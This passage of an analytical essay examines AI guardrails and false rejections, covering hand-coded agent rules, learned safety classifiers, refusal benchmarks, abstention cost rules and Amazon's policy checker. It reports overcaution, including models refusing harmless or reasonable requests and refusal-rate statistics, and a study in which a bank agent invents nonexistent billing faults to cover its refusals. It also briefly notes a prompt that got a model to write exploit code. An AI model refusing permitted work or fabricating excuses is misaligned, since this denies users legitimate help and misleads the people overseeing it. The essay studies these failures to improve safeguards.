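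Taken literally, this rule would make the agent refuse a customer who wrote "You cancelled my flight, so please pay for my hotel", and even one who wrote "I would like compensation". Like a word blocklist, it tests a message's form, not its meaning. Hong and colleagues call the new rule weaker but more precise, and describe the choice as a trade-off between the cost of building it and the risk that remains. For these customers, though, the rule is much stricter than the original policy. If a benchmark adopted the rule as its policy, refusing them would count as correct.

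A better test would include requests that the policy forbids but a sensible employee would grant. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tested people and language models on such decisions. People often allowed small breaches, such as exceeding a price limit by one cent, and 83.3% said they would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted. The models rarely made exceptions. If current models are similar, an agent might refuse a reasonable exception even without a coded rule, and comparing agents with and without rules would not reveal the problem.

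### Commands that look the same

An ownership check works because a database records who the owner is. Agents that run commands on a company's servers often have no similar record showing whether a command is legitimate. In one of Yang's examples, an agent reads a stored password. An engineer may have asked it to find out why a program is failing, or an attacker may have taken control of it to steal the password. The command can be identical in both cases, so a rule that matches patterns in commands can't distinguish them.

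Yang added the extra rules to a set of 170 that already covered cloud services, databases and stored credentials, and accuracy rose only from 48% to 56%. The 189 held-out test actions fall into eight categories, five of which Yang classes as depending on intent. Accuracy stayed at 29% for databases, 50% for software packages and 59% for system monitoring. It rose in the other two, from 52% to 65% for network traffic and from 36% to 48% for deployment systems. These two categories presumably include some commands whose text shows that they are harmful, so the limit applies to individual look-alike commands and not to whole categories.

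The false alarm rates are more worrying for legitimate users. On a set of 630 actions similar to those the rules were designed for, the rules wrongly warned about, held or blocked 2.1% of the harmless ones. On the held-out set, this rose to 22.4% (13 of 58). The additional rules reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through from 52.9% to 33.3%, but the false alarm rate stayed at 22.4%. This is to be expected, because a new blocking rule cannot release a harmless action that an older rule already stops.

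On the held-out actions, the three best language-model judges scored about 84%, with false alarm rates between zero and 6.9%. On the more familiar set, the rules scored 95.4% and beat every judge. Yang worked alone, with a small held-out set and replayed actions, so the percentages could be very different in a company whose agents mostly do routine work.

Yang's results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, whose agents had a fixed set of tasks and tools and, in many cases, a database that contained the answer. Writing more rules, as Digital did for XCON, helps when the rules can use a fact that distinguishes good cases from bad ones. If the cases differ only in why someone wants the action, the rule needs a record of that reason, such as an open repair request, or someone else has to decide.

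### Exceptions in a written policy

Developers could leave the policy in ordinary language and have a language model apply it. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They wrote policies for 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked each model to list every rule the chatbot had broken.

In the simplest policies, each rule applied independently of the others. A harder version added exceptions that can waive another rule and conditional rules that can make another rule stricter. The hardest version expressed the same kinds of rules in invented terms, so that models could not rely on familiar ideas of safety. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of broken rules when it read the whole policy at once and when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context.

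| Policy | Average number of rules | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| With exceptions and conditional rules | 29 | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| The same kinds of rules in invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 12.1% |

An exact match is a demanding standard, since a typical conversation contained about six rule violations and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The harder policies were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline. But when the policies contained exceptions, most models made most of their mistakes on the exceptions.

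A common mistake was applying an exception too readily. In one case, an exception covered users who asked only an ethical question and did not want practical criteria. The user asked an ethical question but requested practical criteria elsewhere in the conversation. GPT-5.5 identified the ethical question and applied the exception anyway.

GPT-5.5 handled exceptions considerably better when it judged one rule at a time, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, improved far more, from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from tracking how rules affect one another, which code does well. A developer could have a model judge whether each condition holds and let software work out which rule takes priority, much as default logic does with birds and penguins. This would help only with exceptions that someone has already written down, which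 are the only kind *SafePyramid* tests.

### When no permitted answer is honest

Rules that are each reasonable can together leave an agent with nothing truthful to say. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, built simulated bank agents from GPT-4o. In the main set-up, the agent had to help customers with their bills but could not open the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and the researchers gradually removed the agent's options for responding honestly.

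At first the agent could send the customer to another department or admit to being an AI. In 360 turns under these conditions it invented nothing, though it revealed information from its instructions or the conversation 62 times. The researchers then removed the billing data and made the agent stay in its role. It began to blame faults that did not exist, such as a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module. It made up similar claims in six of eight long sessions in which most or all of the honest responses were unavailable.

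The study used few sessions and only one model, which is now old. The instructions also allowed "plausible explanations" and hinted at making excuses, and in the strictest condition they included fragments of error messages that the agent could complete, so its inventions were less spontaneous than they might seem. However, the agent invented nothing while honest answers were still available, even with the same permission and hints.

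An agent that invents a fault to explain a refusal can also hide a false rejection. Suppose a rule wrongly blocks a refund and the agent is not allowed to mention its rules. If the agent tells the customer the payment system is down, the customer will wait or complain about the payment system, and the people who maintain the rule will not hear that it was wrong.

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest checking, before each reply, whether the agent can satisfy all its constraints at once, and passing the conversation to a person if it cannot. They have not tested this. Letting the agent say it cannot help may be enough to prevent some of the inventions. The researchers also tried agents for four other parts of the bank. One of these played a compliance officer, and could say things like "I am not authorised to comment" without leaving its role. It invented nothing under conditions that led the other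 four agents to invent things, and started to do so only in the strictest condition.

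## Learned safety filters compared with hand-coded ones

Hand-coded rules often block good outputs because they test form and ignore meaning. Trained models can take some account of meaning and avoid some of the mistakes that word lists make. AI companies now use trained filters against their most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But these filters still block legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set one of its filters to block nearly all questions about biology.

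### From written rules to a score

People also write rules for a learned filter, but they use them to train a model instead of running them on each request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds such a filter. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for which content to block and which to allow. They develop training examples from it, train a small model on them, and check that the model still catches harmful requests. Anthropic calls this kind of filter a constitutional classifier.

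The trained classifier checks both the user's request and the main model's answer. It can handle a question that none of the written rules mention because it relies on how closely the question resembles its training examples. This also causes errors when a harmless question resembles the harmful examples more closely than the harmless ones.

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). From these the filter estimates probabilities for 29 kinds of risk, and it raises a flag if any probability reaches the threshold for that risk. Alibaba calibrates the thresholds separately for users' requests and the model's answers, and for text alone and text with images. Whoever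 runs the model chooses whether a flag produces a report, interrupts the answer or steers it in another direction. Because the filter reuses work the language model has already done, it adds only about 0.8% to 2.3% to the running time of a large model.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *M* is the harm from a miss and *F* is the harm from a false rejection. Blocking is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 1%. The filter will then block a request that has a 2% chance of being harmful, although 98 out of 100 such requests are legitimate.

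The filter can produce those 98 false rejections even if its estimates are correct. A hand-coded rule usually blocks a rare legitimate case because the people who wrote the rule did not think of it, whereas a learned filter may block one that its developers considered and chose to accept blocking. Learned filters also block cases through oversight, since the estimate of *p* is probably least reliable for requests unlike anything in the training examples.

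Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these deliberate false rejections a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts designed to get around the safeguards, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only the harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

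### Safe prompts that look unsafe

Researchers test for false rejections by sending a model requests that it should answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, the first test set devoted to this problem, which has 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. XSTest showed that language models refuse plainly safe requests when the wording resembles something unsafe. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is one example of such a request. Trained systems can therefore make the same mistake as a blocklist, even though they process the whole sentence.

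OR-Bench extended the method to 80,000 prompts. Among 32 models from eight families, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts.

Collections like these are good for finding faults but give little idea of how often ordinary users will meet those faults, because the prompts are chosen for being likely to cause trouble. A model that never refuses anything would also get a perfect score on a test of only safe prompts, so interpreting a low refusal rate requires knowing whether the model refuses requests that it should.

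### Why a refusal rate can mislead

*RefusalBench* covers protein design requests at three levels of risk. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts in which the task stays the same and only the target changes. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, comes from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and is a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. ("Dual-use" describes work that could help people or harm them.) In May 2026, the team sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, and other language models classified the replies.

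The models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To interpret the low rates, the researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse, since they explicitly sought to make something more harmful and gave no defensive or medical purpose. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and all four of Anthropic's, refused every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. Those three would give a biologist few false rejections because they hardly reject anything.

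In this smaller test, the team detected refusals with a hand-coded rule that looked for stock phrases in the first 600 characters of a reply. On a sample of 150 replies, the rule agreed with the language-model judges 97.3% of the time. It missed four cautiously worded refusals and raised no false alarms. A phrase list works well here because models tend to refuse in standard terms.

A very high refusal rate can be as uninformative as a very low one. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9% of the main prompts. Even if that included every borderline and dual-use prompt, it must also have refused about 85% of the benign ones. The team therefore ranked models by the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts, a measure called Youden's J. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but was seventh by overall refusal rate.

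A newer model can have a worse J than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, yet the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests. The drop most likely came from refusing more benign requests.

Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% referred to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from a filter on Anthropic's service and not from the models reasoning about each case. Another test supports this. When they varied the general instructions given to five models on 36 of the prompts, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A separate filter seems to keep some of the consistency of a hand-coded rule, which a model's own judgment lacks.

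### Who decides that a request is legitimate

*RefusalBench* assigns its three risk levels using hand-coded rules. A human protein with no warning in the database is benign. A protein is borderline if its organism requires a high-security laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's priority pathogen list. It is dual-use if the organism requires the highest level of security or is on the US government's list of dangerous agents, or if the database labels the protein a toxin.

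This makes the classification easy to reproduce, but it is based on the protein, not the purpose of the work. The dual-use prompts in the main test mention legitimate research, unlike the 15 requests that every model should refuse. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the starting point for an antidote. A scientist developing one would call a refusal a mistake, but it counts as a success in Youden's J. The score therefore measures how closely a model's refusals follow official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. Weidener and colleagues say it is an open question whether cautious filters prevent serious harm or mainly obstruct research.

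Counting only refusals also misses partial answers. Nine of the 18 leading models often responded to dual-use prompts with some help, some omissions and a warning. For a scientist using the model directly, this may be better than a refusal, but an automated research system, which passes each result to the next step, may use the incomplete answer without anyone noticing. If a model refuses one step outright, the whole process stops.

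The usual scores are also a poor guide to how filters treat harmless requests. Alibaba reports that its filter has an average F1 of 0.836 on text requests and 0.741 on requests that may include images, where Llama Guard 4 scored 0.474. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of harmful requests that the filter catches). It doesn't count the harmless requests that the filter correctly lets through.

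Suppose a filter's precision and recall are both 0.836. If 500 of 1,000 test prompts are harmful, the filter flags 500, 82 of them wrongly, so it blocks 16.4% of the harmless prompts. If only 100 are harmful, it flags 100, about 16 of them wrongly, and blocks 1.8% of the harmless prompts. The F1 score is the same in both tests, but the filter is nine times as likely to block a harmless prompt in the first. *Safety-Flag* is more useful here because it reports false rejection rates directly.

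*PGuard* also describes a way to reduce wrong flags. The fast filter scores all traffic, and a slower model that reasons about its verdict checks only what the filter flags. The hybrid answer checkers in mathematics work the same way.

### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and released Claude Fable 5, which had more, to everyone. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, classifiers looked for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier fired, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, responded instead, so the user normally still got an answer, along with a notice.

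Anthropic gave two reasons for making the filter so broad. First, it no longer thought it was enough to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, as it had before, because the new model could do much more of the work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Second, developing a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

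The announcement said that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false rejection rate. Like Copilot's average match rate, it is also an average over users whose individual rates differ widely. Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist would hardly ever have got an answer about biology from the new model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

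The strongest criticism concerned a fourth filter, for requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic said that users would not be able to see this one (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent no more traffic than average, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. The real share is probably lower, since companies that develop language models are likely to be heavy users.

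A hidden filter makes false rejections nearly impossible to report, because a researcher whose legitimate request set it off would get a poor answer and have no reason to suspect anything except the model. Anthropic soon gave way and switched to a visible fallback like the one for the other three areas. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

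### Four kinds of security work

Security is a hard field for any filter because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
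| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the safety margin causes some false rejections |

Legitimate work appears in every row. Anthropic says defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited activities, such as techniques for avoiding detection. It prohibits them because they help attackers much more. For the second row, it says a legitimate request differs from a harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authority. The text of the request often contains no evidence of either. Yang's rules for AI agents had the same problem with commands that look identical, and a learned filter that examines only text cannot solve it by understanding the text better.

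The boundary between the rows can also move for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

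In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. Although it considered the work routine and defensive, it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

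Retraining a classifier can change its verdict on any request, which is a disadvantage compared with ripple-down rules, where each correction has a limited effect. Here the developers wanted to stop one technique, but the change also hurt programmers who had never heard of it, even though Anthropic lists debugging as benign.

### Rewriting the constitution

To reduce the false rejections in biology, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, its written rules, to describe harmless uses in detail, getting comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now get help from Fable 5 with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

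A word list could not have improved in this way. Developers would have had to delete words, which would also have let through harmful requests containing them, or write exceptions for each combination. With a learned filter, developers can turn a description of a harmless use into examples, and the classifier can generalise from these to questions nobody wrote down. But someone still had to recognise that the use was harmless and describe it. The experts who commented on the constitution had much the same job as those who told McDermott which exceptions XCON was missing.

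The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the 85% figure had little relevance for professional researchers in those areas. Anthropic acknowledged this and advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. To show why legitimate research is hard to separate from dangerous research, it cited captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

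Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says in one place that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which is a different quantity. Part of the reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, which the earlier safeguards had restricted. That change would make the filter fire less often even if it were no better at telling requests apart.

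The announcement is also imprecise about biology. It applies the 85% figure to harmless questions on elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August announcement applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. Neither announcement includes the number of harmful requests that the updated biology filter misses. Anthropic says it checked that the filter still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. But raising the threshold makes any filter fire less often, so the number of misses matters for judging how much of the gain came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

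One result in the September announcement gives a rough idea of how much the filters still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Fable 5.1 completed 55.8% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, completed 60.9%. The gap of about five points remains even though a capable Opus model took over the task when a safeguard was triggered. Some of the gap could be chance. On a test of computer use, Anthropic instead scored Fable 5.1 at zero on any task where the safeguards were triggered.

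Fable 5.2, released in November, kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What a blocked user can find out

When a trained classifier blocks a request, its developers cannot trace the block to a specific line of code. They can examine the constitution and the training examples, but neither shows for certain why the request scored above the threshold.

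Users have even less information about what caused a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a notice appears when the model changes and a label shows which model wrote the answer. It also says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a block can result from something the user did not type and may not have read. For example, if a programmer asks for help with a slow website and one of the project's files contains a malware sample for testing an antivirus program, the file could set off the filter even though the request is ordinary.

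If a block moves the conversation to the older model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps, but the programmer would have to guess that the file was the cause, much as Copilot's users had to guess which word or passage had stopped a suggestion.

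Developers who build on Anthropic's service have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a code that normally indicates success, along with a stop reason. A program that checks only the code would treat the refusal as a completed answer. Anthropic's launch guide for developers recommended configuring the fallback. It also warned that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger the safeguards, because the company had tuned them first for robustness.

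Anthropic's billing rules suggest which of its filters are least accurate. Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any answer appears if the reason was biology, distillation or the development of language models, because it says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It does not charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories, such as cybersecurity. Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive for attackers to probe the filters, but it also means that some people pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

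Learned filters are clearly better than word lists like Copilot's at resisting deliberate evasion. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of which used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. People competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. These results are impressive, but they show only that particular attempts failed, whereas it is possible to prove how a written condition will behave.

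### Checking the person

If a company cannot tell from the text of a request whether the request is legitimate, it can look for evidence elsewhere, as Hong and colleagues did in the airline's database. Anthropic vets people and organisations and applies weaker filters to those it approves.

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. According to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, in August 2026 the programme gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, with access to Mythos to follow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expanded version on 6 October. Teams can apply for whichever of its three access levels suits their work, and all three include Mythos 5.1.

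The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives approved scientists a version of Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research. The other safeguards stay in place, so approval in one field does not give access in another. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others in the US and abroad.

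Verification suits a company that tests its clients' defences every week, since one application covers all its later requests. It helps much less when someone's need is unusual. For example, a hospital technician may urgently need to find out, just once, whether a flaw in an old scanner is exploitable. The technician's reason may be as good as any professional tester's, but the technician may not know that the programme exists, may not qualify, and cannot wait for an application to go through. The classifier will give the technician's request the same score as an attacker's if the words are the same.

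## When to abstain instead of rejecting

A filter that cannot tell the hospital technician from an attacker could pass the request to a reviewer, ask for evidence of a repair job or give a limited answer, rather than reject both. Each of these takes time or money. Designers can use a decision rule that C. K. Chow developed for pattern recognition to weigh that time or money against the harm from releasing or rejecting the request.

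### Comparing three costs

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) credits a 1957 paper by Chow with the idea of letting a machine decline to answer. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes the best balance between wrong answers and unanswered cases. Researchers in this field say that a machine "rejects" a case when it gives no verdict, which for a guardrail means abstaining.

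The expected losses from releasing and rejecting are calculated as they were for a learned filter. If *p* is the probability that a flagged output is bad, *M* the loss from a miss and *R* the loss from a false rejection, releasing the output has an expected loss of *pM* and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*. Abstaining has the same loss, *c*, whether the output is good or bad.

Abstaining is cheaper than releasing if *p* is above *c*/*M*, and cheaper than rejecting if *p* is below 1 − *c*/*R*. It is therefore the cheapest choice when

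*c*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*R*

Such values of *p* exist only if *c*/*M* is less than 1 − *c*/*R*, which means *c* must be less than *MR*/(*M* + *R*). If *c* is greater than that, the guardrail should always release or reject rather than abstain.

In the earlier example of a rule that checked a million outputs, about 8.7% of the 10,940 flags were right. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 100, a false rejection 10 and an abstention 2. The expected loss per flagged output is then 8.7 for releasing it, 9.1 for rejecting it and 2 for abstaining. Over all the flags, the totals are 95,000, 99,900 and about 21,900. Abstaining has the lowest expected loss whenever *p*, the probability that a flag is right, is between 2% and 80%. It would still be the best choice for some values of *p* if an abstention carried any loss below about 9.1.

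The best choice can differ between rules in the same product. In the audit of an airline agent's rules, all 161 blocks by the cancellation rule were correct, so rejection suits that rule. Only 2 of the baggage rule's 42 blocks were correct. With the same costs, rejecting those requests would cost an average of about 9.5 each, releasing them 4.8 and abstaining 2. The developers could keep the baggage rule but have it trigger a question or a review instead of a block.

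### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, but the result also depends on the reviewer, who may release a bad output or reject a good one. Research on "learning to defer" accounts for these errors. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that Madras and colleagues proposed deferral in 2018 to make people and models more accurate and fairer together, and that these methods usually model how well the human expert performs.

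If reviewers release a share *m* of the bad outputs they receive, the expected loss from abstaining is *c* + *pmM*. In the example, if they release 10% of the bad outputs, it rises from 2 to about 2.9, which is still far below that of the other choices. Reviewers can also be too strict. The specialists who evaluated MYCIN would have stopped about three in ten of a colleague's prescriptions, and stopping that share of good outputs would add about 2.7 to the expected loss.

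Rejecting becomes the best choice if a miss is catastrophic. If *M* is 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, releasing a flagged output has an expected loss of about 870. Abstaining has an expected loss of about 89, nearly all of it from bad outputs that reviewers let through. The expected loss from rejecting is still 9.1. Abstaining would beat rejecting only if reviewers released fewer than about one in 120 of the bad outputs.

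This is a good argument for hard stops on actions such as deleting an entire file system. False rejections still happen, but by this calculation they are the lesser harm. The result also depends on *R*, though. If rejecting a good output could lead to a patient's death, *R* would be higher than 10, and rejection might again be the worse choice.

### Ways of abstaining

The options differ in how long they take, who gets to see the user's information and what the user finds out.

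| Form | Delay | Privacy | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing fact | Until the user replies | The user discloses something more | Which fact the decision depends on |
| Warn and let the user decide | Seconds | Nobody else needs to see the output | What the rule objects to |
| Human review | Minutes to days | A stranger may read the output and its context | Often nothing until the decision |
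| Second model | Usually seconds | Another system processes the output | Usually nothing |
| Weaker fallback | Usually seconds | Depends on who runs the fallback | That a switch happened, if there is a notice |
| Partial answer | Little or none | Nobody else needs to see the output | What is missing, if the answer marks it |

Asking the user works well when one fact would settle the case and the user can be trusted to supply it, or when software can check the reply. For example, a doctor can supply a child's age, but an attacker who is asked whether they have permission to test a scanner will say yes.

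A warning relies on the user wanting to avoid the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Doctors normally do (although alert fatigue makes warnings less effective), but someone trying to obtain malware does not.

Human review can handle reasons that nobody foresaw, but until the reviewer answers, the user is no better off than after a rejection. The Philadelphia patients whose doctors needed to phone a pharmacist waited up to three days for a drug. A review therefore needs a deadline and a default for when nobody answers. By the threshold already used for learned filters, releasing has the lower expected loss if *p* is below *R*/(*R* + *M*), which is about 9.1% in the first example. The Shanghai hospital's software released prescriptions after 30 seconds, which makes sense only if most flagged prescriptions were acceptable or the errors were minor.

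A second model answers quickly, but it can miss the same cases as the first check or, like some answer checkers in mathematics, accept nonsense. A fallback such as Fable 5's switch to an older model lets the user keep working, but it may be little better than a rejection for someone whose task needs the stronger model. A partial answer has a similar weakness if it leaves out the rare part of the request and that part was why the user asked.

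A guardrail can combine these forms and reject an action outright only when it has positive evidence of harm. Yang designed AgentTrust this way. A harmless action may trigger a warning or wait for a reviewer, but the system is not supposed to block it outright. In simulated streams totalling 45,000 actions, it blocked no harmless action outright. This is weaker evidence than 45,000 new actions would be, because the simulation replayed verdicts Yang had already measured on much smaller test sets.

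### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks to companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies, such as an airline's refund terms. The guardrail has more than two verdicts. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, and a version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues reports its measured accuracy.

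Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which the company's staff can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. For "I'm full-time and have worked here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?", the premises are that the person is full-time and has worked there for 18 months, and the claim is that they are eligible. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the claim against the rules.

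AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, from Amazon's cloud computing division, recommends an action for each verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim | Rewrite or block the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Add the missing conditions, ask the user or attach a caveat |
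| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | Check the question, then the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations do not agree enough | Ask the user or improve the definitions |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the system's capacity | Split the text or simplify the policy |
| No translations | The policy has no terms for some of the text | Add terms, or filter out irrelevant text |

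"Satisfiable" corresponds to the answer "unknown" in a logic with two kinds of negation. In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot says that $35.40 is not enough for a visitor over 65 to enter a park in the low season. With the senior discount alone, entry costs $35.75 including tax. But the visitor can get in for about $35.34 by buying $15 worth of credits, which the park sells at a reduced price, even though using them reduces the discount. The solver returns one scenario in which the visitor can enter and one in which they cannot, and the chatbot can then mention the credits.

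According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only return findings and don't block anything, and the company's own software controls what happens next. A programmer can still reduce the seven verdicts to two by writing "if not valid, block".

The test results show how damaging that would be. An and colleagues ran 563 questions with answers, some correct and others deliberately altered, through the system three times each, using policies that no person had corrected. The table compares how often different checkers approved the answers.

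| Checker | Correct answers approved | Other answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translations agree | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Amazon's checks, two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether repeated answers are consistent | 976 (86.3%) | 118 (21.1%) |

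An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the strictest setting, meaning only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. They acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. A company that blocked every answer the strictest setting did not call valid would discard 85% of the correct ones.

Under the cost rule, the choice between these checkers depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than an abstention. Suppose every answer that a checker does not approve leads to an abstention, which carries a penalty of 2 and is then resolved correctly. If the penalty for a wrong approval is 100, the total over the whole test is about 4,000 for Amazon's strictest setting and 13,000 for SelfCheckGPT. If it is 10, the totals are about 3,100 and 2,400. Amazon's strictest setting is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong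 approval is more than about 17, or eight to nine times the penalty for an abstention.

### A passenger who was denied boarding

Amazon's system also ran into a rule with a missing exception. An and colleagues had it translate Ryanair's refund policy, which first says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, and later lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned both passages into strict rules, much like "all birds fly" and "no penguin flies". When the chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding they could have a refund, the system returned "impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules.

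A guardrail that could only approve or reject would have withheld a correct answer without showing why. The staff found the fault because of the "impossible" verdict. After several hours of such corrections, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11 but still fewer than half. It wrongly approved none of the 18 others, down from two. The staff had used about two-thirds of these test cases while making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

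The chatbot can also respond to a verdict by rewriting its answer. On manually corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. On the researchers' own test set of altered and unaltered answers, the share rose only from 10.5% to 19.2%. In both cases, the system that gave the feedback also judged the result.

Within five rounds, rewriting produced a valid answer in 83% of the cases first judged invalid and 69% of those first judged satisfiable, but in none of those first judged impossible. When the answer is right and the rules are wrong, rewriting the answer cannot help unless it removes the unusual fact that made the case an exception. Such cases should go to someone who can change the policy.

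The checks also take 5 to 15 seconds on average and work only in US English. A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy has terms for. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The system might approve this if the policy has no term for whether a note is genuine.

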